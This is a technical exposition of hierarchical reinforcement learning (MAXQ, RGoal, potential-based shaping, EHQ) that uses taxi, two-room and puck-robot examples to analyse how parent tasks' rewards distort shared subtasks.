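Feudal learning protects a sub-learner by controlling which rewards it receives. MAXQ, which Thomas Dietterich developed a few years later, instead splits the stored value of calling a subtask into two numbers, one that all the subtask's parents share and one that belongs to a single parent. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) explains the split with a simulated taxi. In the taxi task, several parents call the same sub-learner, whereas each sub-manager in the feudal maze had one manager.

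### The taxi task

The taxi drives on a five-by-five grid with four stops, called R, G, B and Y. A passenger waits at one stop and wants to go to another, or sometimes to the same one. According to a preprint of the same paper, in a copy dated 2008, every action gives a reward of -1, a successful delivery gives +20, and trying to pick up or put down a passenger in the wrong place gives an additional -10. There are 500 states, counting the positions of the taxi and the passenger and the possible destinations.

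Dietterich divided the job into four subtasks. Root is the whole job. It calls Get, which fetches the passenger, and Put, which delivers the passenger. Both call Navigate, which drives to a given stop. The taxi therefore has to learn how to reach R only once, whether it is going there to pick someone up or drop them off.

### How MAXQ splits a value

Suppose a parent $i$ calls a child $a$ in state $s$. The child may be another subtask or a basic action such as moving north. The value of the call is

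$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

Here $V(a,s)$ is the total reward expected while the child runs. The completion function $C(i,s,a)$ is the reward expected from the end of the child until the parent's task is complete. For a basic action, $V$ is the expected immediate reward. For a subtask, $V$ is the value of the best call the subtask can make, which is again the sum of a $V$ term and a $C$ term.

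In Dietterich's example, the taxi is one square south of R, where a passenger is waiting to go to B. The taxi needs one move to reach R, one action to pick up the passenger, seven moves to reach B and one action to put the passenger down. These ten actions cost 10 and the delivery earns 20, so the state is worth 10. MAXQ gets the same number by adding four stored values:

| Stored value | What it covers | Amount | Where MAXQ stores it |
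|---|---|---|---|
| $V$(North) | the move itself | −1 | with the action North |
| $C$(Navigate to R, North) | the rest of the drive to R | 0 | with Navigate |
| $C$(Get, Navigate to R) | the pickup after the drive | −1 | with Get |
| $C$(Root, Get) | the delivery after the pickup | 12 | with Root |

The first two values belong to the drive and are the same for every parent. If the taxi were on the same square with a passenger bound for R, Put would call Navigate and use the same −1 for the drive. It would then add a completion value of 19, which is the reward of 20 minus 1 for putting the passenger down. The drive to R therefore has a value of −2 in Get and 18 in Put, while its value in Navigate stays at −1. In an earlier paper, *The MAXQ Method for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich calls the shared part context-independent and the parent's part context-dependent.

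The split also lets a parent choose between ways of finishing a subtask. Suppose a station has two entrances, three and five moves away, and passengers tip 4 if the taxi drops them at the farther one. Put's completion value is 19 for the nearer entrance and 23 for the farther one, so the totals are 16 and 18 and Put sends the taxi to the farther entrance. If Get is collecting a passenger who can board at either entrance, its totals are −4 and −6, so it chooses the nearer one. The values of the drives are −3 and −5 under both parents.

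However, a parent can express a preference this way only if it can choose between calls. Put can choose which entrance Navigate should drive to, but it can't change the route Navigate takes.

### Pseudo-rewards and the second set of values

A MAXQ subtask may end outside its goal states, so the designer uses a pseudo-reward to mark some endings as better than others. Dietterich usually set it to 0 if the subtask ended in a goal state and to a penalty such as −100 if it ended anywhere else.

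The earlier paper shows why the penalty is needed. Suppose that hitting a wall ends the whole trip with a reward of −5. If the taxi is eight moves from its target, driving there earns a total reward of −8, so Navigate scores 3 points higher by crashing at once. A pseudo-reward of −100 for crashing makes driving to the target the better choice. Dayan and Hinton had dealt with the same problem by taking 10 points from a sub-manager that ended in the wrong state.

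In MAXQ, such a penalty would distort the parent tasks' choices if their values included it. Suppose the steering is unreliable, so that even the best drive ends in a crash one time in twenty, and the drive earns −8 on average in real rewards. Including the penalty lowers that average by 5, to −13. Get might then choose an alternative worth −10, even though the drive earns more real reward. Dietterich says that pseudo-rewards added in this way "contaminate" the completion values throughout the hierarchy.

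MAXQ-Q, the learning algorithm, avoids this by keeping two completion functions for each subtask. The inside function, $\tilde C$, includes the subtask's pseudo-reward and guides its choices. The outside function, $C$, leaves the pseudo-reward out, and parents use it to work out what the subtask is worth. The algorithm updates both in the following order:

1. Subtask $i$, in state $s$, chooses a child $a$ and runs it until it ends. If $a$ is a basic action, the algorithm moves $V(a,s)$ towards the real reward that the action earned.
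2. The algorithm observes the new state $s'$ and finds the child $a^*$ with the highest $\tilde C(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')$. This is the child that the subtask now considers best.
3. It updates the inside function, with the pseudo-reward $\tilde R_i(s')$:

$$\tilde C(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde C(i,s,a) + \alpha\gamma^N\bigl[\tilde R_i(s') + \tilde C(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')\bigr]$$

4. It updates the outside function, without the pseudo-reward:

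$$C(i,s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,C(i,s,a) + \alpha\gamma^N\bigl[C(i,s',a^*) + V(a^*,s')\bigr]$$

5. If the subtask hasn't ended, the algorithm starts again from $s'$.

$N$ is the number of steps that the child took. The taxi task has no discounting, so $\gamma^N$ is 1. If $s'$ ends the subtask, nothing is left to complete, and the pseudo-reward is the only term in either bracket that can be nonzero.

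Suppose both completion values for a move north start at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the taxi hits a wall. Step 1 moves $V$(North) towards the real reward of −5. Step 3 lowers the inside value from 0 to −50, which discourages Navigate from making that move again. Step 4 leaves the outside value at 0 because the drive is over.

Both updates use the same child $a^*$, even if another child has a higher outside value. For a target eight moves away, crashing would have the highest outside value, with a total of −5. But Navigate will not crash, because its inside values include the penalty. The value its parents use should reflect what Navigate will actually do, so it should be −8.

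### A leak in the other direction

The second completion function stops the subtask's pseudo-reward from reaching its parents. In the central failure, as with the box robot, the leak runs from parent to child, so it isn't obvious that a second completion function would stop it.

A variation on the taxi task can test this. Suppose Navigate can reach a stop by a direct route of eight moves or a detour of twelve. Get gives it a proposal reward of 10 whenever it proposes the detour, and Put gives it nothing. If each parent makes half the calls, the detour earns an average of 5 in extra reward. The outcome for Put depends on where the designer records that reward:

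| Where the designer records Get's reward | Value that Navigate gives the detour | Route that Put gets | Cost of the drive in Put's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the moves, as ordinary reward | −7 | detour | 7 |
| In Navigate's inside values only | −7 | detour | 12 |
| With Get | −12 | direct | 8 |

The direct route is worth −8, so Navigate takes the detour in the first two cases. Keeping two completion functions corrects Put's forecast but doesn't change the route. With an accurate forecast, Put could call another subtask if one were available. If there is no alternative, Put loses four moves on every trip, and its forecast correctly accounts for them.

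MAXQ defines pseudo-rewards more strictly than the second case requires. In the 2000 paper, a pseudo-reward depends only on the state in which the subtask ends. Both routes end at the same stop, so a designer who followed that definition couldn't reward one more than the other. The designer also couldn't reward a sub-learner for making proposals without finishing, since the pseudo-reward comes only at the end. The definition therefore excludes some proposal rewards whether or not the subtask and its parents keep separate values.

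The third case, which does protect Put, depends on a different part of MAXQ. Dietterich needed it when he gave the taxi a fuel tank and a penalty of 20 for running out. MAXQ normally stores rewards with the basic actions, so a move that emptied the tank would bring a large penalty that Navigate could not predict unless it kept track of the fuel. But Navigate can't do anything about the fuel, because Root decides when to refuel. Dietterich calls this the hierarchical credit assignment problem. To solve it, he has the designer divide up the reward and label each part with the level that should learn from it. The penalty for making a move goes to the move itself, and the fuel penalty goes to Root's completion values.

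Labelling Get's proposal reward in the same way would keep it out of Navigate. Dietterich thought designers would usually find it easy to divide up rewards, but left automating this to future research. Proposal rewards may be easier to label than a fuel penalty, because the program can identify which parent gives the reward and could attach that parent's name to it without working out which task was responsible.

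With the reward recorded at Get, Navigate never takes the detour. If there is a good reason to take it during Get, the designer can add a second subtask that drives by the detour. In Get, the direct route would then have a value of −9 and the detour −3, including Get's own reward of 10 for the detour and the penalty for the pickup. In Put, the values would be 11 and 7. Get would therefore choose the detour and Put the direct route, and both would use the same accurate values for the two drives. If Get's reward is badly chosen, it leads only Get to make bad choices. But the designer has to foresee the preference, and the system has to learn another subtask.

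### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

MAXQ-Q is designed to learn a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy maximizes that subtask's own reward given its children's policies, regardless of which parent called it. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy the hierarchy allows, even if this means a subtask earns less of its own reward than it could.

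Dietterich illustrates the difference with two rooms joined by an upper and a lower door. A robot starts in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right one, and each move gives a reward of -1. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. One subtask, Exit, gets the robot out of the left room, and both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0.

Suppose the robot is two moves from the lower door and four from the upper. Exit uses the lower door because it is nearer, and the whole trip takes $2 + 6 = 8$ moves. Leaving by the upper door would take $4 + 2 = 6$. The policy that uses the lower door is recursively optimal, since each subtask takes the shortest path to its own goal. The policy that uses the upper door is hierarchically optimal, but its Exit subtask takes two more moves than necessary.

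The designer could correct this by setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower, which are the values of the two doors for the rest of the trip. The totals for Exit would then be −6 through the upper door and −8 through the lower, so it would take the upper door. But the designer has to already know the solution to the rest of the problem, and the pseudo-rewards become wrong as soon as the goal moves.

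### When the way of reaching a subgoal matters

The two-room example is a serious objection to reuse. A parent task's success often depends on how a subtask finishes as well as whether it finishes, and a value that ignores the parent doesn't account for this. Dietterich gives the example of a shopper who needs milk and camera film. The nearest shop is the best place to buy milk, but a more distant one sells both. A subtask that has learned only to buy milk sends the shopper to the nearest shop, and the shopper then has to make another trip for the film.

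The robot takes two moves too many even though the values in Exit's tables are correct for leaving the room. The designer caused the error by leaving something out of the subgoal that mattered for the parent task. The robot can lose reward even when both doors are equally near. Exit's values then don't favor either door, but the choice may matter a lot for the parent task.

Badly chosen pseudo-rewards can reduce the whole system's reward without limit. Suppose a square beside the upper door carries a penalty of 1,000, and the designer has added a pseudo-reward of −10,000 for leaving by the lower door. The policy for the Exit subtask then uses the upper door and incurs the 1,000 penalty. Dietterich points out that increasing this penalty can make the difference between the two kinds of optimal policy arbitrarily large.

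Subtasks can also satisfy their own tests in ways that defeat the parent. In another version of the two rooms, the robot can also move west, and the designer allows the right-hand subtask to count leaving the room as success. From most squares, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left room, succeeds at leaving that one too, and repeats this forever. A related problem came up in Ronald Parr's maze of hallways, where a subtask for leaving a hallway has to require the robot to reach a different intersection from the one it came from. Otherwise the robot would learn to step back to where it started, which is the easiest way to satisfy the test. These are cases of specification gaming by a subgoal, but separate values for parents would not prevent them because the fault is in the test of success.

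### Dietterich's reply

Dietterich concedes that recursively optimal policies may be much worse than hierarchically optimal ones, but he argues in his preprint that they are usually worth the loss because they make subtasks independent of context. If Exit's values depend only on leaving the room, the robot can use them wherever the goal is, and Exit's state doesn't need to include the goal's location. He describes the subtask's end condition and pseudo-reward as "a barrier" between the subtask and its context.

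He considers an alternative, HAMQ, a method by Parr and Stuart Russell that finds a hierarchically optimal policy. The designer writes a partial program, and the algorithm learns the remaining choices while taking the whole calling context into account. For the two rooms, HAMQ would learn to use the upper door for a goal near the top and the lower door for a goal near the bottom. To do so, it has to include values from the right-hand room in Exit's value function, so Exit needs separate values for different goals. In general, HAMQ can't reuse one subtask solution in several contexts.

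Keeping the values separate stops Exit from learning which door its parent needs, but it would also stop a parent's false reward from reaching Exit. That is a good reason to prefer MAXQ where the central failure is concerned. Because the separation blocks useful and false rewards alike, whether it is worthwhile depends on how much parents differ and how often they reward the wrong behavior.

Dietterich also suggests ways of relaxing the barrier. A designer can create a few versions of a subtask that differ only in their pseudo-rewards and let the parent choose among them. An algorithm by Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin guesses the value of each door, solves the problem, then improves the guesses and solves it again. It eventually reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but this may take as long as solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

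His last suggestion is to update the pseudo-reward during learning. Each time a subtask ends, its pseudo-reward for the final state would move towards the parent's value for that state. Exit's pseudo-rewards would gradually approach −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one.

With a second parent, this would bring back the original problem. Suppose parent A's goal is near the upper door, as before, and parent B's is two moves from the lower door and six from the upper. If both use the same Exit, each pseudo-reward becomes an average weighted by each parent's share of the calls. When the robot is two moves from the lower door and four from the upper, Exit switches to the upper door once A makes more than three quarters of the calls. B's trips from that square then take ten moves instead of four. A's preference affects a value that B relies on, even though neither parent has made a proposal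 reward or reported a false value.

### Results on the taxi task

Splitting values saves memory only when subtasks leave out parts of the state that don't affect them. For the basic taxi task, ordinary Q-learning stores 3,000 values, and MAXQ stores 14,000 if every subtask keeps track of the full state. Navigate doesn't need the passenger's position or destination, so its completion table can shrink from 8,000 values to 400. Similar reductions elsewhere bring the total down to 632. Dietterich proved that MAXQ-Q still reaches a recursively optimal policy if these omissions meet certain conditions.

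He tested the method on a "fickle" taxi task, in which passengers change their destination with probability 0.3 just after the taxi sets off with them. The taxi also moved to one side or the other of its intended direction a fifth of the time. He tuned each method separately and averaged the results of 100 runs. MAXQ with reduced states reached the best performance the hierarchy allows after about 40,000 steps, and ordinary Q-learning took roughly twice as long. With full states, MAXQ learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning. On this task, then, the gain in speed depended on letting subtasks ignore parts of the state.

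Ordinary Q-learning could eventually do better than the hierarchy. When a passenger changes destination, Navigate still drives to the old one before Put can send it to the new one. In the earlier paper, Dietterich reported the size of this loss for a version of the fickle taxi. The best policy without a hierarchy averaged a reward of 1.172 per step, and the best policy within the hierarchy averaged 1.002, about 15 per cent less. MAXQ reached the lower figure quickly, while ordinary Q-learning came close to the higher one but didn't reach it in 10,000 trials.

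Most of this loss could be recovered once the subtasks had learned. Dietterich let the system choose again from the top of the hierarchy after every move, instead of waiting for Navigate to finish. Performance fell at first because parents needed completion values for states they had rarely visited. It then rose to the best possible level. This works because MAXQ's values can be added up at any moment to compare every path through the hierarchy.

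The fuel version shows a similar saving in memory. It has 8,750 states, for which ordinary Q-learning stores 61,250 values and MAXQ stores 18,253. MAXQ learned much faster and reached a higher level, although Dietterich could not get ordinary Q-learning to settle on the best policy within 50,000 trials. Even with separate values, a parent that tried a subtask before it was competent could store a very low value for it and never call it again. To prevent this, Dietterich had to slow down learning at the upper levels, so that a parent updated its values only after the subtask's own estimates had become fairly consistent.

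MAXQ also learned faster than ordinary Q-learning on two mazes. With reduced states, it learned about three times as fast on a ten-by-ten grid that Leslie Kaelbling had designed. On Parr's maze, it learned about ten times as fast, even though its subtasks could ignore almost nothing about the state and it stored 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for Q-learning. Dietterich also reports that MAXQ did better than feudal learning on Dayan and Hinton's maze, but gives no figures. He attributes this to parent tasks in MAXQ adding their children's estimated values to their own, which feudal managers don't do.

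These experiments are good evidence that several parents can share a skill and learn faster as a result. They barely test the objection from the two rooms, because Navigate ends at one particular stop whichever parent calls it, and MAXQ's policy on the fickle taxi was also hierarchically optimal. No parent rewarded proposals either, so the protection against a parent's false reward follows from the way MAXQ stores values but has not been tested directly.

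### RGoal and the part of a value that tasks can share

RGoal makes a simpler split. Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Unlimited Recursive Subroutine Calls*, start from the observation that journeys to different goals often share their first stretch. Suppose an agent in state $s$ is heading for a subgoal $g$ on its way to a final goal $G$. The value of an action $a$ is

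$$Q_G\bigl((s,g),a\bigr) = Q(s,g,a) + V_G(g)$$

where $Q(s,g,a)$ is the reward expected until the agent reaches the subgoal and $V_G(g)$ is the reward expected from there to the final goal. If a ladder is three moves away and the shelf is six moves beyond it, the two parts are −3 and −6. If the next task needs the ladder at a window ten moves away, the second part changes to −10 and the first stays at −3. All tasks that need the ladder can therefore share what the agent has learned about reaching it.

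The final goal does not affect how the agent walks to the ladder, because $V_G(g)$ adds the same amount to the value of every action along the way and so cancels out when the agent compares them. As with MAXQ's barrier, the parent's value does not affect the subtask's choices.

Unlike MAXQ, RGoal does not store the parent's part separately. It calculates $V_G(g)$ from the same table, as the value of starting at $g$ and heading for $G$. This saves memory, but a false value in the table could affect both parts. If a reward inflated the value of the trip from the ladder to the shelf, the error would appear in the shared value of that trip and in the second part of any longer plan that included it.

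The experiments subtracted 1 from the agent's reward for each subroutine call, the opposite of a proposal reward. If a designer rewarded calls instead, the agent could stall as the box robot did, by calling one subroutine after another without moving.

Ichisugi and colleagues tested RGoal in a maze with twenty landmarks. Each episode started at one randomly chosen landmark and ended at another, and the results are averages of ten runs. They varied how deeply the agent could nest subroutine calls. Allowing more nesting generally made learning faster, although a limit of 100 was slightly slower than a limit of 4. The agent that could not call subroutines had the best final score. The others scored somewhat worse because they sometimes took longer routes through landmarks. When the researchers gradually reduced the randomness in the agent's choices, it eventually found the best routes, which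 used no subroutines.

In a second experiment, the agent first trained only on the 60 of the 380 landmark pairs that were no more than eight squares apart. The longer it trained on these, the faster it then learned the full set. In a third experiment, after two million steps of this training, the agent simulated each new trip before making it, joining up short trips whose values it had already learned. With enough simulation, it found approximate routes almost immediately. The paper gives these results as curves and doesn't compare RGoal with MAXQ or any other hierarchical method.

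RGoal avoids the two-door problem because each of its subroutines ends in exactly one state, which is the same for every parent. The shared value already includes any penalties along the way. But a subgoal such as "leave the room" or "hold the box" covers many states, and RGoal would need a separate subgoal for each one that makes a difference to a parent. Ichisugi and colleagues acknowledge that subroutines with several possible endings would be easier to reuse, but say that allowing them could increase the computation needed for values or make them less accurate.

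## Paying a subtask for the state it leaves behind

RGoal gives each subroutine a single end state, so it makes no difference to a parent how the subroutine finished. A subgoal such as "leave the room" covers many end states, some better for the parent than others. The parent can therefore reward the sub-learner according to the state it leaves behind. The sub-learner can't earn this reward by proposing an action and then withdrawing it, but it may be able to earn it repeatedly by undoing a result and producing it again. The best result of a subtask may also differ from one parent to another.

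### The robot that drops its puck

Suppose a robot has to pick up a puck and carry it home. To speed up learning, the designer adds a reward for grasping the puck. The robot can then grasp the puck, drop it and grasp it again, earning the reward each time without ever going home.

Van Vliet (2010), in *Accelerating flat reinforcement learning on a robot by using subgoals*, describes this loop as something a robot "can quickly discover". He takes the task from Mataric's *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (1994), in which a small group of real robots learned to collect pucks. Those robots could not have learned the loop by choosing to drop the puck, because Mataric hard-wired grasping and dropping, along with the conditions that triggered them (*Learning in Multi-Robot Systems*, 1996). A robot closed its gripper when it sensed a puck between its fingers and opened it on reaching home.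 It learned only when to search, head home, rest or move away from other robots.

Mataric rewarded grasping and penalised dropping a puck away from home. Van Vliet interprets the penalty as a guard against the loop. The puck story is therefore a warning about what a reward for grasping could lead to, not a report of what Mataric's robots did.

Her extra rewards seem to have helped. In 15-minute trials, robots rewarded only for delivering pucks learned at most a third of the correct choices. Robots rewarded for several events, including grasping, learned at least half, and those that also received progress signals learned at least two thirds. The extra rewards may not account for all of the improvement, because the robots with a single reward used Q-learning and the others used a simple running total of rewards.

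Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) observed a loop of this kind in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in a loop and kept collecting the reward. Such a loop yields a net reward if the reward for moving closer exceeds the penalty for moving away. Mataric's signal for heading home penalized moving away as well as rewarding getting closer.

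Another remedy is to reward each subgoal only once, which stops the learner from looping back to collect the same reward. The learner's state must then record which subgoals it has already reached. Van Vliet tested this on one leg of a small humanoid robot that had to step onto a platform. He also let the leg pursue each subgoal only within a limited region of positions. In simulation, one subgoal made learning about three times as fast, and two or three made it about nine times as fast. However, the leg still had to pass through every subgoal to earn its reward, and its final movements were slower when it had more subgoals, probably because the subgoals lay off the best path.

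Learning was only about 1.5 times as fast on the real leg, but van Vliet had simplified the task there, which left less room for improvement. The reward for standing on the platform also depended on a force sensor in the toe, which got stuck several times, so the robot received that reward when it kicked its own behind. He left those runs out of his results.

### A bonus that cancels out

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a more general solution in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. The learner then receives a bonus for each move from $s$ to $s'$, in addition to its ordinary reward. *Inverse RL* writes the bonus as

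$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The action $a$ appears on the left but not on the right, so the bonus depends only on where the move started and ended.

The bonuses cancel when the learner adds them up along a path. Over $n$ steps from $s_0$ to $s_n$, their discounted sum is

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

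The potentials in the middle cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the task never ends, the last term, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$, shrinks towards zero, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task does end, the designer sets the potential of every end state to zero. Either way, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. No policy can change the starting state, so this term is the same for every policy, and the best policy with the bonus is also the best without it.

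Suppose the potential is 5 while the robot holds the puck and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Grasping the puck earns $0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$. Dropping it on the next step earns $0.9 \times 0 - 5 = -5$, which is discounted to $-4.5$. The robot therefore gains nothing from the cycle, however many times it grasps and drops the puck.

Suppose the robot starts next to the puck, and an honest delivery takes one step to grasp the puck, four to carry it and one to put it down at home for a reward of 10. The delivery is worth $0.9^5 \times 10$, or about 5.9. The table compares it with grasping and dropping forever:

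| What the robot does | No bonus | 5 for every grasp | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers the puck | 5.9 | 10.9 | 5.9 |
| Grasps and drops forever | 0 | 26.3 | 0 |

With the potential-based bonus, the robot gets 4.5 for grasping the puck but loses 0.5 on each step it carries the puck and 5 when it puts the puck down. After discounting, these losses exactly cancel the gain. The bonus still helps because the learner gets a signal as soon as it grasps the puck, without first having to reach home by luck. A learner with this bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but starts with the potentials already in its stored values, so the bonus is like a first guess that experience can correct.

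*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the 1999 result also showed potential-based shaping to be the only kind of added reward that preserves the set of best policies whatever the environment's dynamics. Any other bonus will change the best policy in some environment, though it may be harmless in the designer's intended one.

According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on bonuses that are simpler than potential-based rewards but can change the best policy. Studies that reported faster learning with potentials mostly used grid worlds or other systems with few variables.

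### What the theorem leaves out

In the box example, P1's reward for proposing *b* depends on the action, not on the state the action leads to. It therefore doesn't have this form, and the theorem doesn't protect P2.

A potential can produce the reward of 0.2 for each withdrawn proposal. If the potential is −2 while the subtask is unfinished and 0 once it ends, a withdrawal earns $0.9 \times (-2) + 2 = 0.2$, as before, but a grip that ends the subtask now earns a bonus of 2. Gripping from above is then worth $0.9 + 2 = 2.9$, while withdrawing forever is still worth 2.0, so the sub-learner no longer stalls. The original reward caused stalling because P1 didn't include the matching bonus for ending the subtask.

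*Calculus on MDPs* credits Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) with extending the theorem to potentials that depend on the action, and lists other versions in which the potential also changes over time. With a potential $\Phi(s,a)$, the bonuses sum to $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, which depends on the first action, so the learner has to add the potential back before it compares its options. For example, a potential of −1 for *b* and 0 for *a* gives *b* a bonus of 1 and raises its stored value from 0.2 to 1.2. Adding −1 restores the correct 0.2. But if only P1 gives the bonus, and P1 accounts for a share $p$ of *b*'s updates, the stored value is $0.2 + p$. P2 would then have to subtract $p$, which it may have no way to determine.

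Even a potential that depends only on the state shifts the stored value of each action in state $s$ by $-\Phi(s)$. The shift is the same for every action, so it does not affect the sub-learner's choice, but it can affect the choice of a parent that compares this sub-learner with a rival. In the stalling example, the parent would choose the gripper, with a stored value of 2.9, over the trolley, with 1.0, unless it first added $\Phi(s) = -2$ to recover the gripper's true value of 0.9.

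Potentials work well with several parents. Suppose two parents share one sub-learner that doesn't record which parent called it, and they use different potentials that are both zero at the end of the subtask. If each parent's share of the experience is the same in every state and for every action, the average of their bonuses is the bonus for the average potential, so the bonuses still cancel and neither parent changes the sub-learner's best policy. But if one parent calls mainly from one part of the building, the average is different there and the bonuses may not cancel exactly.

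Requiring every end state to have a potential of zero is a problem when the parent task depends on how the subtask ends. In the two-room example, the nearest door was not the best one for the whole trip, but Exit will still choose it if the bonus cancels completely. If the designer gives the doors different potentials and doesn't remove them at the end, the difference remains in Exit's total reward and can change which door it chooses. Using the bonus to favor a particular door therefore means giving up the guarantee that it preserves the subtask's own best policy.

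### How EHQ sets the payment

Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes (2008) deliberately give up that guarantee in *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*. In their algorithm, EHQ, a parent pays a child subtask extra for finishing in one state instead of another, and calculates the amounts from its own learned values. They compare this to buying a car under a contract that doesn't specify the colour. A buyer who prefers red can offer a bonus for a red car, and the supplier will provide one if the bonus exceeds the extra cost.

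Money also moves from child to parent. EHQ borrows the idea of buying control of the world from Baum's Hayek machine, but each subtask has only one agent, so there is no real auction. The child simply bids the full amount it expects to earn. One call works as follows:

1. The parent sets a subsidy for each state $e$ in which the child could finish:

$$\text{subsidy}(e) = V_{\text{parent}}(e) - \min_{e'} V_{\text{parent}}(e')$$

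Here $V_{\text{parent}}(e)$ is the parent's expected total reward from $e$ onwards. The subtask gets no reward for ending in the worst end state. For any other end state, it gets the amount by which that state's $V_{\text{parent}}$ exceeds the worst one's.

2. The child chooses actions by its own stored values until its task ends. It then adds the subsidy for its end state to its last reward.

3. The parent credits itself with the child's bid and subtracts the subsidy. If the child took $N$ steps and finished in $e$, the parent's reward for the call is

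$$r = \text{bid} - \gamma^N\,\text{subsidy}(e)$$

4. The parent updates two stored values for the call. One moves towards $r$, and the other moves towards the discounted value of the best action the parent can take from $e$.

Dietterich's two rooms show how this changes the child's choice. Without discounting, the upper door is worth −2 to the parent and the lower one −6. Once the parent has learned these values, it offers a subsidy of 4 for the upper door and nothing for the lower:

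| | Upper door | Lower door |
|---|---|---|
| Exit's own moves | −4 | −2 |
| Subsidy | 4 | 0 |
| Exit's total | 0 | −2 |
| Whole trip | −6 | −8 |

Exit now chooses the upper door and bids 0. The parent receives 0, pays 4 and expects −2 for the rest of the trip, for a total of −6, which is the true cost. The subsidy doesn't distort the parent's forecast because the parent gets it back through the bid. If the parent adds 100 to both subsidies, Exit's bid rises by 100 and the parent is no worse off. A subsidy for the wrong door does leave the parent worse off, because the bid rises by the subsidy minus the extra cost of the longer route.

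EHQ's parent learns the values of the doors, whereas a designer sets MAXQ's pseudo-rewards by hand. If the goal moves, the parent's values change and the subsidies change with them, but Exit then has to relearn its own values before its choices and bids are right again.

Schultink and colleagues found it very helpful to calculate subsidies only over end states that the child subtask had reached. In one of their tasks, the subtask for leaving a room had 72 end states but could reach only 12 of them. Ignoring the others saved computation and seemed to make the subsidies steadier in large tasks.

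### What the experiments found

The main test, HOFuel, adds a fuel tank to the two rooms. The vehicle starts in the left room with five units of fuel and uses one per move. It can refuel only in that room. Each move gives a reward of −1, moving with an empty tank gives another −10, and reaching the goal in the right room gives 10. If the subtask is optimized only for leaving the left room, the vehicle goes through the lower door without refuelling, and the total reward for the trip is −50. The best policy refuels and goes through the upper door, for a total of 3.

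Schultink and colleagues compared EHQ with MAXQ's learning algorithm and ordinary Q-learning across 5,000 basic actions. EHQ and ordinary Q-learning both learned the policy worth 3, while MAXQ settled on the one worth −50. Both hierarchical methods included the fuel level in the state of the subtask for leaving the room, so MAXQ had the information it needed, but under MAXQ that subtask gave no reward for leaving with a full tank.

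The subsidies did not settle at exactly the right amounts, but they were close enough to make the better exit more rewarding. Schultink and colleagues suggest the subsidies were inexact because they had tuned the learning settings for a good policy rather than accurate subsidies, and because the parent had little experience of the less promising states.

EHQ did no better than MAXQ on two larger tasks. On Dietterich's basic taxi task, where the nearest-exit problem doesn't arise, it learned the same policy as MAXQ but more slowly. Schultink and colleagues had expected a difference on a version with a fuel tank and 5,500 states, but concluded that the two kinds of optimal policy hardly differed there. They attribute the slower learning to EHQ's extra stored values, to parents that can't directly observe the rewards their children receive, and to subsidies that keep changing while the child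 learns.

The evidence that subsidies improve a policy therefore comes from one task with 144 states, in which ordinary Q-learning performed equally well. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it works where a hierarchy is most needed. Schultink and colleagues also do not prove that EHQ reaches a hierarchically optimal policy. If the subsidies settle, the problem reduces to one that MAXQ can solve, and each subtask will reach its best policy for those subsidies. But there is no proof that they settle at amounts that give the best policy for the whole hierarchy.

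### One child with two paying parents

EHQ allows several parents to call the same child. Schultink and colleagues say that a child's values depend on its calling context because they include the expected subsidy, but they do not discuss parents that offer different subsidies. Their printed algorithm passes the caller's subsidies to the child at each call but stores the child's values only by subtask, state and action. Two parents' subsidies would therefore affect the same stored values.

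The two rooms can show what would follow. Parent A is the one above, and parent B is the one from the MAXQ example whose goal is near the lower door. B offers 4 for the lower door and nothing for the upper. If A makes a share $p$ of the calls and Exit tries the doors at the same rates for both parents, its stored values tend to

$$\text{upper} = -4 + 4p \qquad \text{lower} = -2 + 4(1-p)$$

Once $p$ exceeds 0.75, Exit chooses the upper door for both parents, and B's trips again take ten moves. Updating MAXQ's pseudo-rewards from the parents' values would produce the same threshold.

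EHQ adds an error in the parents' forecasts. At $p = 0.8$, Exit's stored value for the upper door is −0.8, and this is the bid that both parents receive:

| | Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|---|
| Exit's bid | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Subsidy paid | −4 | 0 |
| Rest of the trip | −2 | −6 |
| Parent's forecast | −6.8 | −6.8 |
| True value | −6 | −10 |

A pays 4 on each of its calls but gets only 3.2 back through the bid. B receives the same 3.2 without having paid anything. B now rates a ten-move trip at −6.8, so it would turn down another subtask that could complete the trip for −8. The payments balance over all the calls, since A loses 0.8 on four calls in five and B gains 3.2 on the fifth. Conservation prevents the parents as a group from creating value, but one parent's payment can still inflate another's forecast.

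This is value contamination, and it happens even though there is no proposal reward, A's subsidy measures a real benefit, and Exit has to produce a real result to earn it. The stored values remain reusable only if the parents benefit from the same end states or if the child can't affect which end state it leaves behind.

Separate values for each caller would fix both errors. For A, Exit would store 0 for the upper door and −2 for the lower. For B, it would store −4 and 2. Each parent would get the right door and an accurate forecast, but Exit would have to learn the way to each door twice. Alternatively, each door could be its own subgoal, with one shared value for reaching it, and the parents could choose between the doors. That works for two doors, but in HOFuel the fuel level also matters, and the subtask can end in any of 12 states.

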